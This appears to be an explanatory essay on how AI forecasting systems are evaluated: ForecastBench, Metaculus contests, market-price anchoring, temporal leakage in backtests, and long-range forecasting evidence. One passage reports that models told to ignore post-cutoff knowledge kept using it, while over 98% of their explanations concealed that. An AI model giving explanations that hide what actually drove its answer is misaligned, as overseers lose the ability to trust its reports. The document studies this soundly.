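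Good Judgment also objects to ForecastBench's questions. Two of the institute's own examples of market questions were whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment regards these as effectively dataset questions, because a sports database or a temperature record can answer them. That is a bit harsh, since no database contains the goals of a future tournament, but neither question resembles the problems with little data that Good Judgment's clients bring. The company adds that its clients mostly want probabilities across a range of outcomes, while ForecastBench asks only yes-or-no questions. The institute planned to add range questions in the autumn.

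### What the market price contributes

An earlier post by the institute reported that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, where 1 is a perfect straight-line match. Good Judgment complains that nobody has examined whether the leading systems forecast for themselves or repackage market prices.

Many entries stay close to the market. Dominus found correlations above 0.95 with market prices in 77 of 531 sets of forecasts. One anonymous system near the top of the table came within half a percentage point of the market price 67% of the time. This doesn't prove copying, because the price on about half of the market questions is already within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any sensible forecaster will be near it.

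A more informative test is whether a forecaster improves on the market price. Dominus took the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions and repeatedly drew random samples from each entry's questions to see how much luck could have affected its score. Only the May 2026 version of Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) beat the market when each entry was tested on its own.

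Two entries appeared to beat the market in 527 tests, but chance alone could explain both. Most entries were clearly worse than the market, but about 90 were close enough that their true margin could be zero. If none of those 90 had a real advantage, about two would still appear to beat the market. Dominus therefore applied a standard correction for multiple tests, which keeps the expected share of false findings at 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were worse than the market and none was better.

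Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the human comparison all along, but less convincing for Cassi. The institute singled out Cassi because it led the table, and the August test used many of the same forecasts. The correction is meant to guard against picking the leader after seeing the scores.

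Dominus also writes that the 442 entries did worse than the price they were handed, which overstates the result. The test used the newer price, and someone who copied the older one would have lost to it by about 0.0076. On the published table of 273 entries, 239 scored no better than the newer price and 204 no better than the older one. So most entries failed to improve on a number that was already in front of them, but not quite as many as the headline implies. The same detail makes Cassi and the superforecasters look better, because they came out ahead of a price with ten more days of news in it. (Cassi may have had that news too, since entrants can look up live prices.)

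The reanalysis is an unreviewed forum post, though Dominus published the code and the method. Putting its margins for Cassi and the superforecasters through the Brier Index formula reproduces their public scores of 76.6 and 75.6, which confirms the formula and those two margins. The count of 442 is still unconfirmed, and someone else would have to recompute it from the full set of forecasts.

Another of Dominus's findings matters more for global risks. ForecastBench runs its own simple models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without. Their median index on market questions is 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50% every time. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so the models that were given the price did slightly worse than the price itself.

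These are plain models without the research tools of a system like Cassi's, and a good search might find much of the information in the market price. Still, a system that does well on ForecastBench may be relying on prices set by thousands of bettors, and the main ranking doesn't show how well it would do without them. That matters for questions with no busy market, such as the number of deaths from resistant infections in 2050.

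### Interest rates in the Financial Times

The Financial Times compared an AI forecaster with the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. It tested the AI retrospectively on decisions from November 2024 onwards and limited what the AI could know about later events. According to Good Judgment, which employs the superforecasters, the AI did as well as the market but no better, while superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. The AI's explanations show that it matched the market because it drew on market forecasts. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers."

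Good Judgment's main example is the Federal Reserve's rate cut in September 2025. The superforecasters held at 100%, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI dropped below 90% before it caught up. Because the cut happened, a forecast of 100% scores a perfect 0, while 92% scores 0.0064 and 88% scores 0.0144. These differences are tiny, and 100% would have scored the worst possible 1 if the Federal Reserve had not cut rates. The Federal Reserve normally makes eight scheduled rate decisions a year, so a test that starts in late 2024 contains fewer than twenty of them.

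The test shows that one AI system anchored to market trackers didn't resist a market's overreaction. It doesn't establish Good Judgment's conclusion that such systems are structurally unable to do so. The developers could tell the system to form its own view before looking at prices, or hide the prices from it. Federal Reserve decisions are among the most closely watched events in finance, so forecasting them as well as the market did is a respectable result. It is still unknown whether the system could forecast events that have no market to consult.

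### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs a contest that avoids several of ForecastBench's problems. Bots (automated AI forecasters) and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions in the same season. Metaculus chooses the professionals for their records on its site. They get three days for each question and can see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments. The bots answer in the last hour and a half and can't see what the professionals said. So the human forecasts are fresh, and the humans get some of the teamwork that Good Judgment finds missing from ForecastBench.

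Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that 173 bots competed on 297 questions in spring 2026, and that professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus formed the bot team from the ten bots with the best results on the other questions, so a bot could not get onto the team by being lucky on the 99 used to compare bots with professionals. On a yes-or-no question, a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

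For an event that happens, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the bots said 60% and the professionals 70%, the bots score −15. If both said the same, they score 0. An average of −20 on yes-or-no questions would mean that the bots typically gave the correct answer about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

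| Contest | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots showed no clear improvement across the first four contests. In the fourth, Metaculus put the probability of such a large human lead arising by luck at one in 100,000. By spring 2026 the lead had almost disappeared. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer contest, so two equally good teams would end up at least this far apart 93.5% of the time. The change between spring and summer is also too small to be meaningful. In February, Metaculus had projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

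These results are better evidence of parity than ForecastBench's p-values, because the spring contest's 95% interval, from −4.87 to 2.37, also limits how large any remaining gap could be. On yes-or-no questions, the ends of that interval correspond to the bots giving the correct answer about 5% less probability than the professionals did and about 2% more. The interval is less than half as wide as the one from April–June 2025, although the number of questions was nearly the same (99 and 93). The bots' forecasts must therefore have moved much closer to the professionals' on individual questions as well as on average.

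In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. The bots were ahead on questions with numerical answers and behind on the other types. Forecasts of resistance and energy use are mostly numerical, so this result would be encouraging if it were repeated on more questions, but there were only 27 numerical ones.

The bot team combines the work of ten competing developers, so nobody can buy it. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, and professionals took nine of the top ten places when Metaculus ranked people and bots individually. In summer they took six, including the top four. Adding more bots doesn't help either. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, so the choice of bots matters a lot.

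Most people who ask an AI about the future use an ordinary chatbot, which is even less accurate than the specialised systems. Metaculus tests many standard models with a single fixed prompt and a news search. In spring, the best of these used GPT-5.1 and came 18th. It was the first season in which none of them reached the top ten. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander estimates that ordinary models are only about six months behind the specialised systems. If so, the gap matters less to people planning for next year than to those who need a forecast now.

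### Why winning a cup proves less

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. The Hindustan Times reported that Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The result attracted attention, but it is weaker evidence than the contest with the professionals because the cup has only about fifty questions a season and hundreds of entrants. If 500 people each guess fifty coin tosses, the best of them will probably get about 35 right by luck alone. Forecasters do have real skill, but the winner of a large field has nearly always been lucky as well. Preseen came third in the spring cup and missed the top five in the summer one, which is the kind of change one would expect when luck affects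 the rankings.

The cup also rewards effort, because entrants earn the most points by being close to the right answer for the longest time. The best strategy is to answer every question early and update often, which is much easier for a bot than for a person with limited time. *AI forecasting in 2026* illustrates the effect on rankings with the spring cup, where a standard Claude model with a news search came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. Only 54 entrants forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, and the model also ranked 33rd among those, in the bottom half.

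The cup's human entrants are also less carefully selected than the contest's professionals. Anyone can enter the cup, and the best forecasters may choose not to. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches.

Bots taking three of the top five places is still some evidence of skill. Luck could easily explain the result if bots made up half of the regular entrants, but probably not if they were a small minority. The Metaculus comparison doesn't depend on the share of entrants that were bots, because Metaculus chooses the two teams before comparing them.

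### What the questions were about

Metaculus lists 17 subjects for its spring contest, including health and pandemics, and environment and climate. Energy isn't one of them, although some questions touch on it, such as one about the average price of petrol in the United States in April 2026. There seems to be no published count of the health or energy questions for either this contest or ForecastBench. If the 99 questions that the professionals answered had been spread evenly over the 17 subjects, each would have had about six, which is far too few to judge accuracy on any one subject.

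The known examples also differ from the slow problems that people want to ask about. The health examples are the bird flu question and one from the summer cup about whether a hantavirus outbreak on a ship would infect at least five people who had not been on board. Both concern sudden outbreaks that news reports follow day by day, whereas antimicrobial resistance builds up over years and is detected in hospital laboratories. The energy example, also from the cup, was about the price of Brent crude oil, which traders set every day and which reveals little about world energy use in 2050.

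Nearly all the scored forecasts were about events less than half a year ahead. The spring contest opened on 7 January and its questions resolved by the end of May. The cup covers about four months. ForecastBench includes some longer questions, such as the one about Mars, but they can't affect the ranking until they resolve. The superforecasters answered 90 market questions in July 2024, and two years later 33 of those questions had still not counted towards their score.

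## Whether tests on past events can replace waiting

In a backtest, a forecaster answers questions about past events and is allowed only the information available at some earlier date. Since the outcomes are already known, researchers can score thousands of forecasts on the same day. Questions are also plentiful. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into some 52,000 questions, whereas the Metaculus contest between bots and professionals had about 300 in the spring.

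Backtests also make it easy to tell whether a change to a system helped. A developer who adds a search tool can ask the same questions with and without it, so neither version gets easier questions. For slow problems, the main advantage of backtests is that they can cover long periods. Anyone can score a 25-year forecast of drug resistance today if it uses the records of 1999 to predict resistance in 2024.

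A test on past events works only if the forecaster doesn't know what happened. People remember the past too well to take such a test, but a language model can be tested on events after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Temporal leakage is any path by which later knowledge still reaches the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes leaks through the choice of questions, search engines and the training data.

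### Questions that give away their answers

Many long-term questions, like the one about halving colds by 2040, can resolve early in only one direction, and a model that has the date of a backtest can use this to infer the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that has the test's date of 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because the question could have resolved by then only if she had died.

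At least 3.8% of the questions that Halawi and colleagues used to test their 2024 system could be included only because the event had already happened. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, and the war had already begun. In another dataset the share was at least 10%. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the day of the test. This rules out most long-term questions. A 2020 question about whether an event would happen by 2040 can't be included, even if the event has already happened.

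Writing the questions after the events causes a different problem, because newspapers seldom report what didn't happen. One dataset built from news includes a question about whether a body will be found inside a trash can on a particular street in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. The dataset's creators added altered questions with the opposite answer, but even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly by exploiting patterns in them. Someone who now writes questions about resistance as of 2016 will similarly think of the microbes that spread and forget the ones that faded away.

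Chandak and colleagues had a second model remove hints from their questions. When they skipped this step, training on the questions made their forecaster worse, possibly because it learned to look for the hints. Some hints are hard to remove. One of their questions asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Parliament had scheduled a vote, but the wording also suggests that the vote confirmed someone.

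### Searches that reach past the date

Most search engines can limit results to a range of dates, but the limits are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues limited a search for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation, to pages from January to September 2024. The results included a page dated 14 January that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Websites often update a page without changing its date, and comments or sidebars can include newer information.

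Search results can leak information about later events even when every page is correctly dated, because today's search engine selects and ranks the pages. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, although Wuhan is a huge city and the institute became world-famous only during the pandemic. In a backtest about the risks of 2020, the order of those results would be a hint of the pandemic.

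Some developers have a model discard any article that mentions events after the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues point out that this can also make a forecaster look too good. An article that was updated later may have originally contained a wrong prediction that would have misled the forecaster at the time, and the filter removes that prediction along with the update.

A safer method is to search only an archive saved at the time. Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of news sites and stopped the search one month before each question's resolution. The search still improved their forecasts a lot. But such an archive is incomplete, partly because Reuters and the Associated Press don't allow copying, so a test that relies on one may understate how well the same system could forecast with the whole web.

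### Models that know more than they should

A company's stated cutoff is a guide for users and can be wrong by months. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o. When asked when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model replied that it had no information about a meeting. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that this could have been a guess, since in October newspapers were already discussing a November visit.

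Knowledge of events after a model's cutoff can also come from training on users' preferences, or from the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot. Anthropic reportedly told a model with a November 2024 cutoff, through such instructions, that Donald Trump had been inaugurated in January 2025. The release date is a much firmer limit, as long as the developer doesn't change the model or its instructions afterwards.

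Using an older model leaves more events to test it on, but *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that newer models predict better when a question depends on recent trends. Another option is to tell a new model to ignore what it knows. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tried this by telling nine models to answer 477 Metaculus questions using only knowledge from before 2023. Of these questions, 201 had resolved before every model's cutoff, so the models had probably seen the answers, and the other 276 had resolved after every cutoff.

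If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the gap in their Brier scores. The newer questions weren't noticeably harder, judging by people's early Brier scores on Metaculus, which were 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one.

One question was whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 100%, citing ratification by the parliaments of Turkey and Hungary, which happened only in 2023. Most leaks were harder to see. When the models had to explain their reasoning, more than 98% of the explanations didn't mention later events, but knowledge of those events still improved the scores. The improvement was larger for models trained specifically to reason. Reading the explanations therefore can't establish that a backtest is free of leaks.

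The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. If so, knowledge of resistance rates in hospital laboratories might be easier to suppress than knowledge of a pandemic, but the study had no category for health.

### Measuring the leak

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) showed that this check fails because scores can differ even without leakage. The study scored five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did clearly better on questions that resolved sooner after the cutoff, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative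 to the crowd. The likely reason is that a model's knowledge is more out of date for later events, which makes them harder to forecast.

A backtest's scores reflect both this legitimate knowledge and leakage, and Zhang and Stadie prove that no one can separate the two using the scores alone. If a model has a Brier score of 0.15 on old questions, its score without leakage could be anywhere from 0.15 to 1, the worst possible. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't narrow this range.

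They then work out how much damage a partial leak does, assuming that it pulls the forecast towards the truth. If the honest Brier score on a question is *b* and the leak moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the outcome, the score improves by

*b* × *w*(2 − *w*).

Suppose the forecast without a leak is 40% and the event happened, so *b* is 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, cuts the score by three quarters, to 0.09. Leaks also lower the score most when *b* is large. This happens on outcomes that surprised people, for which a warning would have been most valuable.

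Researchers need an outside reference to measure leakage. One method is to check whether a model's errors jump suddenly at its training cutoff. This would suggest leakage, because legitimate knowledge should become less useful gradually, whereas memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff. Another method is to compare the model with a control model that can't have seen the outcomes but whose legitimate knowledge becomes less useful in the same way. If the tested model's Brier score worsens from 0.14 on the older questions to 0.20 on the newer ones, and the control's worsens from 0.17 to 0.21, the estimated leakage is 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02. The tested model's adjusted score on the older questions is then 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.16. The estimate depends on the choice of control. When Zhang and Stadie used the outdated GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control, the estimated leakage for their main test model rose to 0.055.

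To test their methods, the researchers deliberately leaked answers into a model's training data. They trained two copies of the model on the same texts, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions. One such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. On the hardest fifth of the questions, 64 documents improved it by 0.128. The jump at the cutoff revealed the leak at the right date, but the leak's size estimated from that jump was 0.052, about twice the true average of 0.024, so the method is better at finding leaks than at correcting scores.

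For leading models, the corrections were mostly too small to detect. Five models looked contaminated on the usual check, but none had significant leakage once Zhang and Stadie compared them with a suitable control. These five may still have smaller leaks, because the comparisons could reliably detect only leaks of about 0.05 to 0.10. GPT-5.5, however, showed a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). Only 60 of the questions in that test came from before the cutoff, and the jump can't simply be added to the model's score on all past events.

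### Claims of parity that rest on backtests

Published claims that AI matches the best human forecasters have depended on much smaller differences. In 2024 Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety announced that language models were superhuman forecasters. On 177 past Metaculus questions, their system had a Brier score of 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952. The system was ahead only after the researchers adjusted its probabilities with Platt scaling, which they didn't do for the crowd. Before that, it scored 0.0999. Danny Halawi, who led work on the 2024 system described earlier, reported that the result didn't hold on a different set of questions.

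Alur and colleagues did a more careful backtest on two past rounds of ForecastBench. Their system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.111. They found leaked information in 1.65% of their search results, but a system reads many results for each question. If it reads 20 and the leaks occur at random, about 28% of the questions will have at least one. Their system's lead of 0.003 is less than a tenth of the smallest leak that Zhang and Stadie could reliably detect. Alur and colleagues also ran a live test, but they said its 64 questions were too few to distinguish their system from the market.

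In live contests since then, AI systems have performed about as well as strong human forecasters. Those contests used newer systems, so they don't show that the earlier claims were right. The Financial Times test of interest-rate forecasts was also a backtest, and its limits on the information available to the AI deserve the same scrutiny.

### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can also train a model from scratch on text from before a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several such models, including TiMaGPT, a series of twelve small models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, and ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) notes that model families with yearly cutoffs serve mainly to keep hindsight out of financial research. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented a model trained only on text written before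 1931.

Such models could show how accuracy changes with the forecast horizon. An examiner could ask Talkie to forecast 1935, 1950 and 1980, and see how far ahead its forecasts stop beating a prediction of "no change". The examiner could also use the 1999 version of ChronoGPT to forecast resistance in 2024, and repeat the test from other starting points with later versions.

There seem to be no published scores for long-range forecasts by these models. Their makers have mostly measured surprise, which is the improbability a model assigns to the words in a description of an event. In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, Talkie's makers report that surprise rises after the cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. Surprise is a poor substitute for a forecast, because it rises with unfamiliar words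 such as "transistor" as well as with unlikely events. Levine and colleagues plan to measure how forecasting improves with model size and worsens over longer horizons. A test needs many probabilities, which are missing from the Talkie answers reported in The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. Those answers express doubt that there will be a second world war and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railways.

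The models' weak abilities would also make poor forecasts hard to interpret. Talkie has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and is one of the largest of its kind. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found that it answered 56% of a set of easy school science questions correctly, while a modern model less than a third of its size got 77%. When they asked about events from before its cutoff, Talkie gave the right year and some correct details for 34.5% of them. Their own model, TypewriterLM, did so for 6.2%. *Chronologic* (2026) also reports that Talkie is fairly weak when it has to answer in its own words. If such a model failed to predict the energy use of 1970, nobody could tell whether 1970 was unpredictable or the model had learned too little about 1930. A success would be more interesting, but it would come from a different system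 than the one people consult today.

The training data are also limited. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from one collection of books in Harvard's library, weighted towards American publications. A 1913 cutoff is useless for antimicrobial resistance because Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin only in 1928. Models with cutoffs around 2000 suit the subject much better, but the largest of the yearly models built for finance has only four billion parameters.

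Some information from after the cutoff date leaks even into these models. Talkie's makers avoided using modern AI tools to read scanned pages because such tools can insert present-day facts into old text, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains. Talkie could still name the president of the United States in 1936. TypewriterLM described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which Luo and colleagues traced to a library record that dated a long-running series by its first volume. They found leaks for less than 1% of later events. A larger difficulty is that the examiner knows what happened in the twentieth century and will be tempted to ask about world wars and atomic bombs. It would be fairer to base the questions on predictions that people published at the time, including the forgotten ones.

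### Solar installations in 2024

A single question shows how many of these leaks can occur together. Suppose that an examiner in 2026 takes a model with a stated cutoff of December 2023. The examiner asks it, as of the end of that month, whether the world will install more than 500 gigawatts of solar power in 2024. (All figures in this example are invented.)

The first danger is that hindsight can influence the choice of question. The examiner may have picked solar power because energy agencies are known to have underestimated it, and 500 gigawatts because that number separates good forecasts from bad ones. A model could then do well just by expecting surprises. The examiner can avoid this with a fixed rule, such as asking about every energy source and setting each threshold 25% above the latest figure published before the forecast date.

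The model may also have learned the answer in training. If the developer released it in August 2024, its later training may have included reports of how much solar power China installed that spring. The examiner would do better to ask about 2025 or use a model released before 2024.

Web search can also reveal the outcome to the system being tested. A page called "Solar outlook for 2024", dated November 2023, may since have been updated with the final figure. Even if the old outlooks are unchanged, the search engine may rank the most accurate one first because other websites have linked to it since.

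Official figures can carry later information into a test, which is easy to overlook because they look like harmless background. At the end of 2023, the total for that year was still an estimate. Suppose it was 350 gigawatts and statisticians later raised it to 420. A forecaster who expected 25% growth would have predicted 438 gigawatts at the time and answered "no". With the revised figure, the same method gives 525 and the answer "yes". A table downloaded in 2026 contains the revised figure, with no sign that it was changed. Paleka and colleagues mention a famous case from finance. In 2002 the energy company Enron drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer show the original numbers. Avoiding this problem requires copies of the data as they stood on the forecast date.

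Revisions can change the outcome too. If the first total for 2024 is 490 gigawatts and the total in a later edition is 510, the question resolves differently depending on the edition. Two agencies may also disagree because one counts the direct current that panels produce and the other counts the smaller amount of alternating current that reaches the grid. The resolution rule therefore has to name the source and the edition, and the examiner mustn't choose them after seeing the forecast.

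Finally, the developer may have tried fifty versions of the system on these same questions and published the best. Because the developer knew the answers when choosing that version, its score may overstate its forecasting skill even if no version had seen the answers.

### When a backtest counts as evidence

A backtest can support a claim about accuracy if the questions follow a rule like the one for solar power, the events come after the model's release, and the research uses only archives and figures saved at the time. The release date severely limits how far ahead the tested forecasts can reach. If a company released a model in April 2025, a clean test in October 2026 can cover forecasts of at most 18 months, and the limit is shortest for the newest models, which people most want to use.

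The developer also has to hold back some questions until the system is finished. Chandak and colleagues, for example, trained their model on events up to April 2025, when its original version came out, and didn't look at its results for May to August until the end.

One test period isn't enough, even with thousands of questions. Many political and economic questions about 2025 depended on who won the American election in November 2024, so a system that treated one candidate's victory as certain could score very well or very badly depending on whether that candidate won. Paleka and colleagues recommend several separate periods, each with its own forecast date, so that no single event decides the result. For energy, one forecast date before an oil shock and one after it would be more informative than another thousand questions from the same year.

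The claimed advantage must also be larger than the effect of any leak that the checks could have missed. A lead of 0.003 over superforecasters is too small, while a lead of 0.15 over "no change" might be enough. Running the same version of the system on open questions for a few months also helps. If it clearly beats its baseline in the backtest but not in the live test, leakage is an obvious possible explanation, although the live questions may also have been harder.

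Weaker backtests can still help a developer compare two versions of a system, because much of the leakage may affect both equally. But if one version searches more thoroughly, it will also find more of the leaked pages and appear better at forecasting than it is.

A poor result can be informative even when some answers have leaked into a model's training data, because leaks usually improve scores. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked four Claude models about past Polymarket questions without letting them search. They counted every question resolved from 30 June 2025 as new to the models, although their own table gives three of the four a later cutoff. Even with that possible help, the models' Brier scores were only 0.024 to 0.033 better than the score from always forecasting the base rate. If a system can't beat a forecast of "no change" on thirty years of resistance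 data, even though its training data covered those years, people have good reason not to trust its forecast for 2050.

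## Whether accuracy over months carries over to decades

The live contests cover about half a year, and a clean backtest of a recent model can cover a year and a half at most. Anyone who trusts an AI forecast for 2050 therefore assumes that skill shown over months lasts for decades. No AI forecaster is old enough to have a record that long, and the evidence from human forecasters is mixed. Over 25 years, specialists clearly beat simple baselines on the spread of nuclear weapons but only narrowly on changes to national borders. In a larger tournament, short-run accuracy did not help identify whose estimates for 2100 to trust.

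### Why forecasts get worse with distance

Suppose that 30% of a country's samples of some bacterium resist the standard drug. Each year the share moves up or down at random, with a standard deviation (the typical size of a change) of 2 percentage points. The numbers are invented. If each change is independent of the ones before, the series is a random walk. Some changes cancel others, so the share drifts away from its starting point more slowly than time passes. The squares of the standard deviations add up, which makes the typical distance after *n* years

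√(*n* × 2²) = 2√*n* percentage points.

This is 2 points after one year, 4 after four years and 10 after 25.

The best single guess for a random walk is today's value, so nobody can beat "no change" without extra information. Suppose an AI forecaster learns from its research exactly what next year's share will be. Its one-year forecast then has no error, but its 25-year forecast still depends on 24 unknown yearly changes, so the typical error at that range falls only from 10 points to 9.8. Measured in squared error, its skill against "no change" drops from 1 at one year to 0.04 at 25 years. In a random walk, the research into the present that Schwarz emphasises loses most of its value within a few years.

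Many slow series also have a trend. If resistance rises by an average of 1 point a year, the trend is smaller than the random changes over one year (1 point against 2) but much larger over 25 years (25 points against 10), so a long-range forecast of a steady trend can be useful. But the forecaster has to estimate the trend from past data. With 20 years of data, the estimate will typically be off by 2 ÷ √20, or about 0.45 points a year, which grows to 11 points over 25 years. Together with the random changes, this makes the typical error 15 points.

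Even that figure assumes that the trend continues. If better hospital hygiene turns the yearly rise of 1 point into a fall of half a point after five years, the share after 25 years will be around 25%, while extrapolation gives 55%. That 30-point miss is twice the typical error, and more data from before the change would not have helped, because they would not reflect the new hygiene. A forecaster can allow for a break by giving it some probability and widening the range, but that takes judgment about medicine and politics.

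The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly death forecasts from dozens of research groups, measured the decline over shorter periods. Errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead. In a random walk, errors grow with the square root of time, so they would be about 4.5 times as large (√20). The match may be partly luck, since deaths in an epidemic come in waves rather than following a random walk, but the increase in errors shows that forecasts can lose much of their accuracy within five months.

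### Why old predictions teach little

Luke Muehlhauser examined predictions made decades ago to help Open Philanthropy decide how far to rely on long-range forecasts in its grants. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he concluded that little could be learned from them about how accurate such forecasts are.

Many old long-range forecasts were too vague to score. Someone predicted in 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how reliable. Others were precise but hard to check. One prediction from 1967 was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000, but the two sources available for checking it disagreed substantially, and one counted people from age 15. Few forecasters gave probabilities, so nobody can tell whether someone who was right half the time was overconfident or well calibrated. There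 was seldom a baseline to show how hard the predictions had been. There was also seldom a plan to check them, which might have made the forecasters more careful.

Muehlhauser commissioned a study of more than 400 old forecasts, but it caused new problems by scoring every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1975 someone described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. The study counted this as wrong by 13 years, because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. It also included a forecast that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, which doesn't predict a first occurrence at all.

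Muehlhauser learned a little more from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had collected experts' probabilities on political and economic questions since the 1980s. Tetlock has written that the experts' accuracy declined towards chance five years out. Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found a smaller decline than he had assumed. On Tetlock's measure of discrimination, forecasts for one or two years ahead captured about 16% of the variation in outcomes, and longer forecasts, mostly for three to five years, captured about 13%.

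Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, where the term superforecaster comes from, mostly asked about events in the next six months. About 375 days before a question closed, its ordinary forecasters were no better than chance at picking the right side of 50%. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and about as well as they did 125 days before closing. This suggests that carefully selected people can forecast with skill a year ahead. But the questions that stayed open for a year may have been easier in other ways, and a year is much shorter than 25 years.

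### Forecasts that are 25 years old

Tetlock also asked 13 experts in 1988 and 34 in 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored their answers, the last of which came due in 2022. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, mostly countries, would openly become a nuclear power. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a border would move or a region would break away. The researchers chose things that change slowly so that the forecasters would have a reasonable chance of predicting them.

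| Average Brier score | No change | Base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

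The base-rate forecast has an advantage because it uses the true frequency of changes over the whole period, which nobody could have known in 1997. The nuclear weapons specialists still beat it easily at 10 and 25 years. On average, they gave a probability of 72% to the changes that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't.

Brier scores rose with the forecast horizon partly because change is more likely over longer periods, which also makes the baselines' scores worse. Measuring skill against the base rate allows for this. By that measure, the specialists' skill on nuclear weapons fell from about 0.67 at 10 years to about 0.50 at 25 years, and their skill on borders fell from about 0.36 to about 0.12. Expertise on borders gave no advantage at any horizon. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the engineering needed for a bomb follows well-understood principles, while political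 science has no comparable account of why borders change. Forecasts of energy use and drug resistance depend on both kinds of knowledge, so this study doesn't show which of the two results they will resemble.

The evidence is thinner than the table suggests. Only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers. The study counts five changes because two of them were on both the 1988 and the 1997 lists. Its main significance test treats 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon as separate observations, although the same few countries appear repeatedly. The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. It is somewhat encouraging that they did so well under these conditions. Tetlock and colleagues present the study as a reason to run better ones, and admit that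 they asked easy questions about a calm period.

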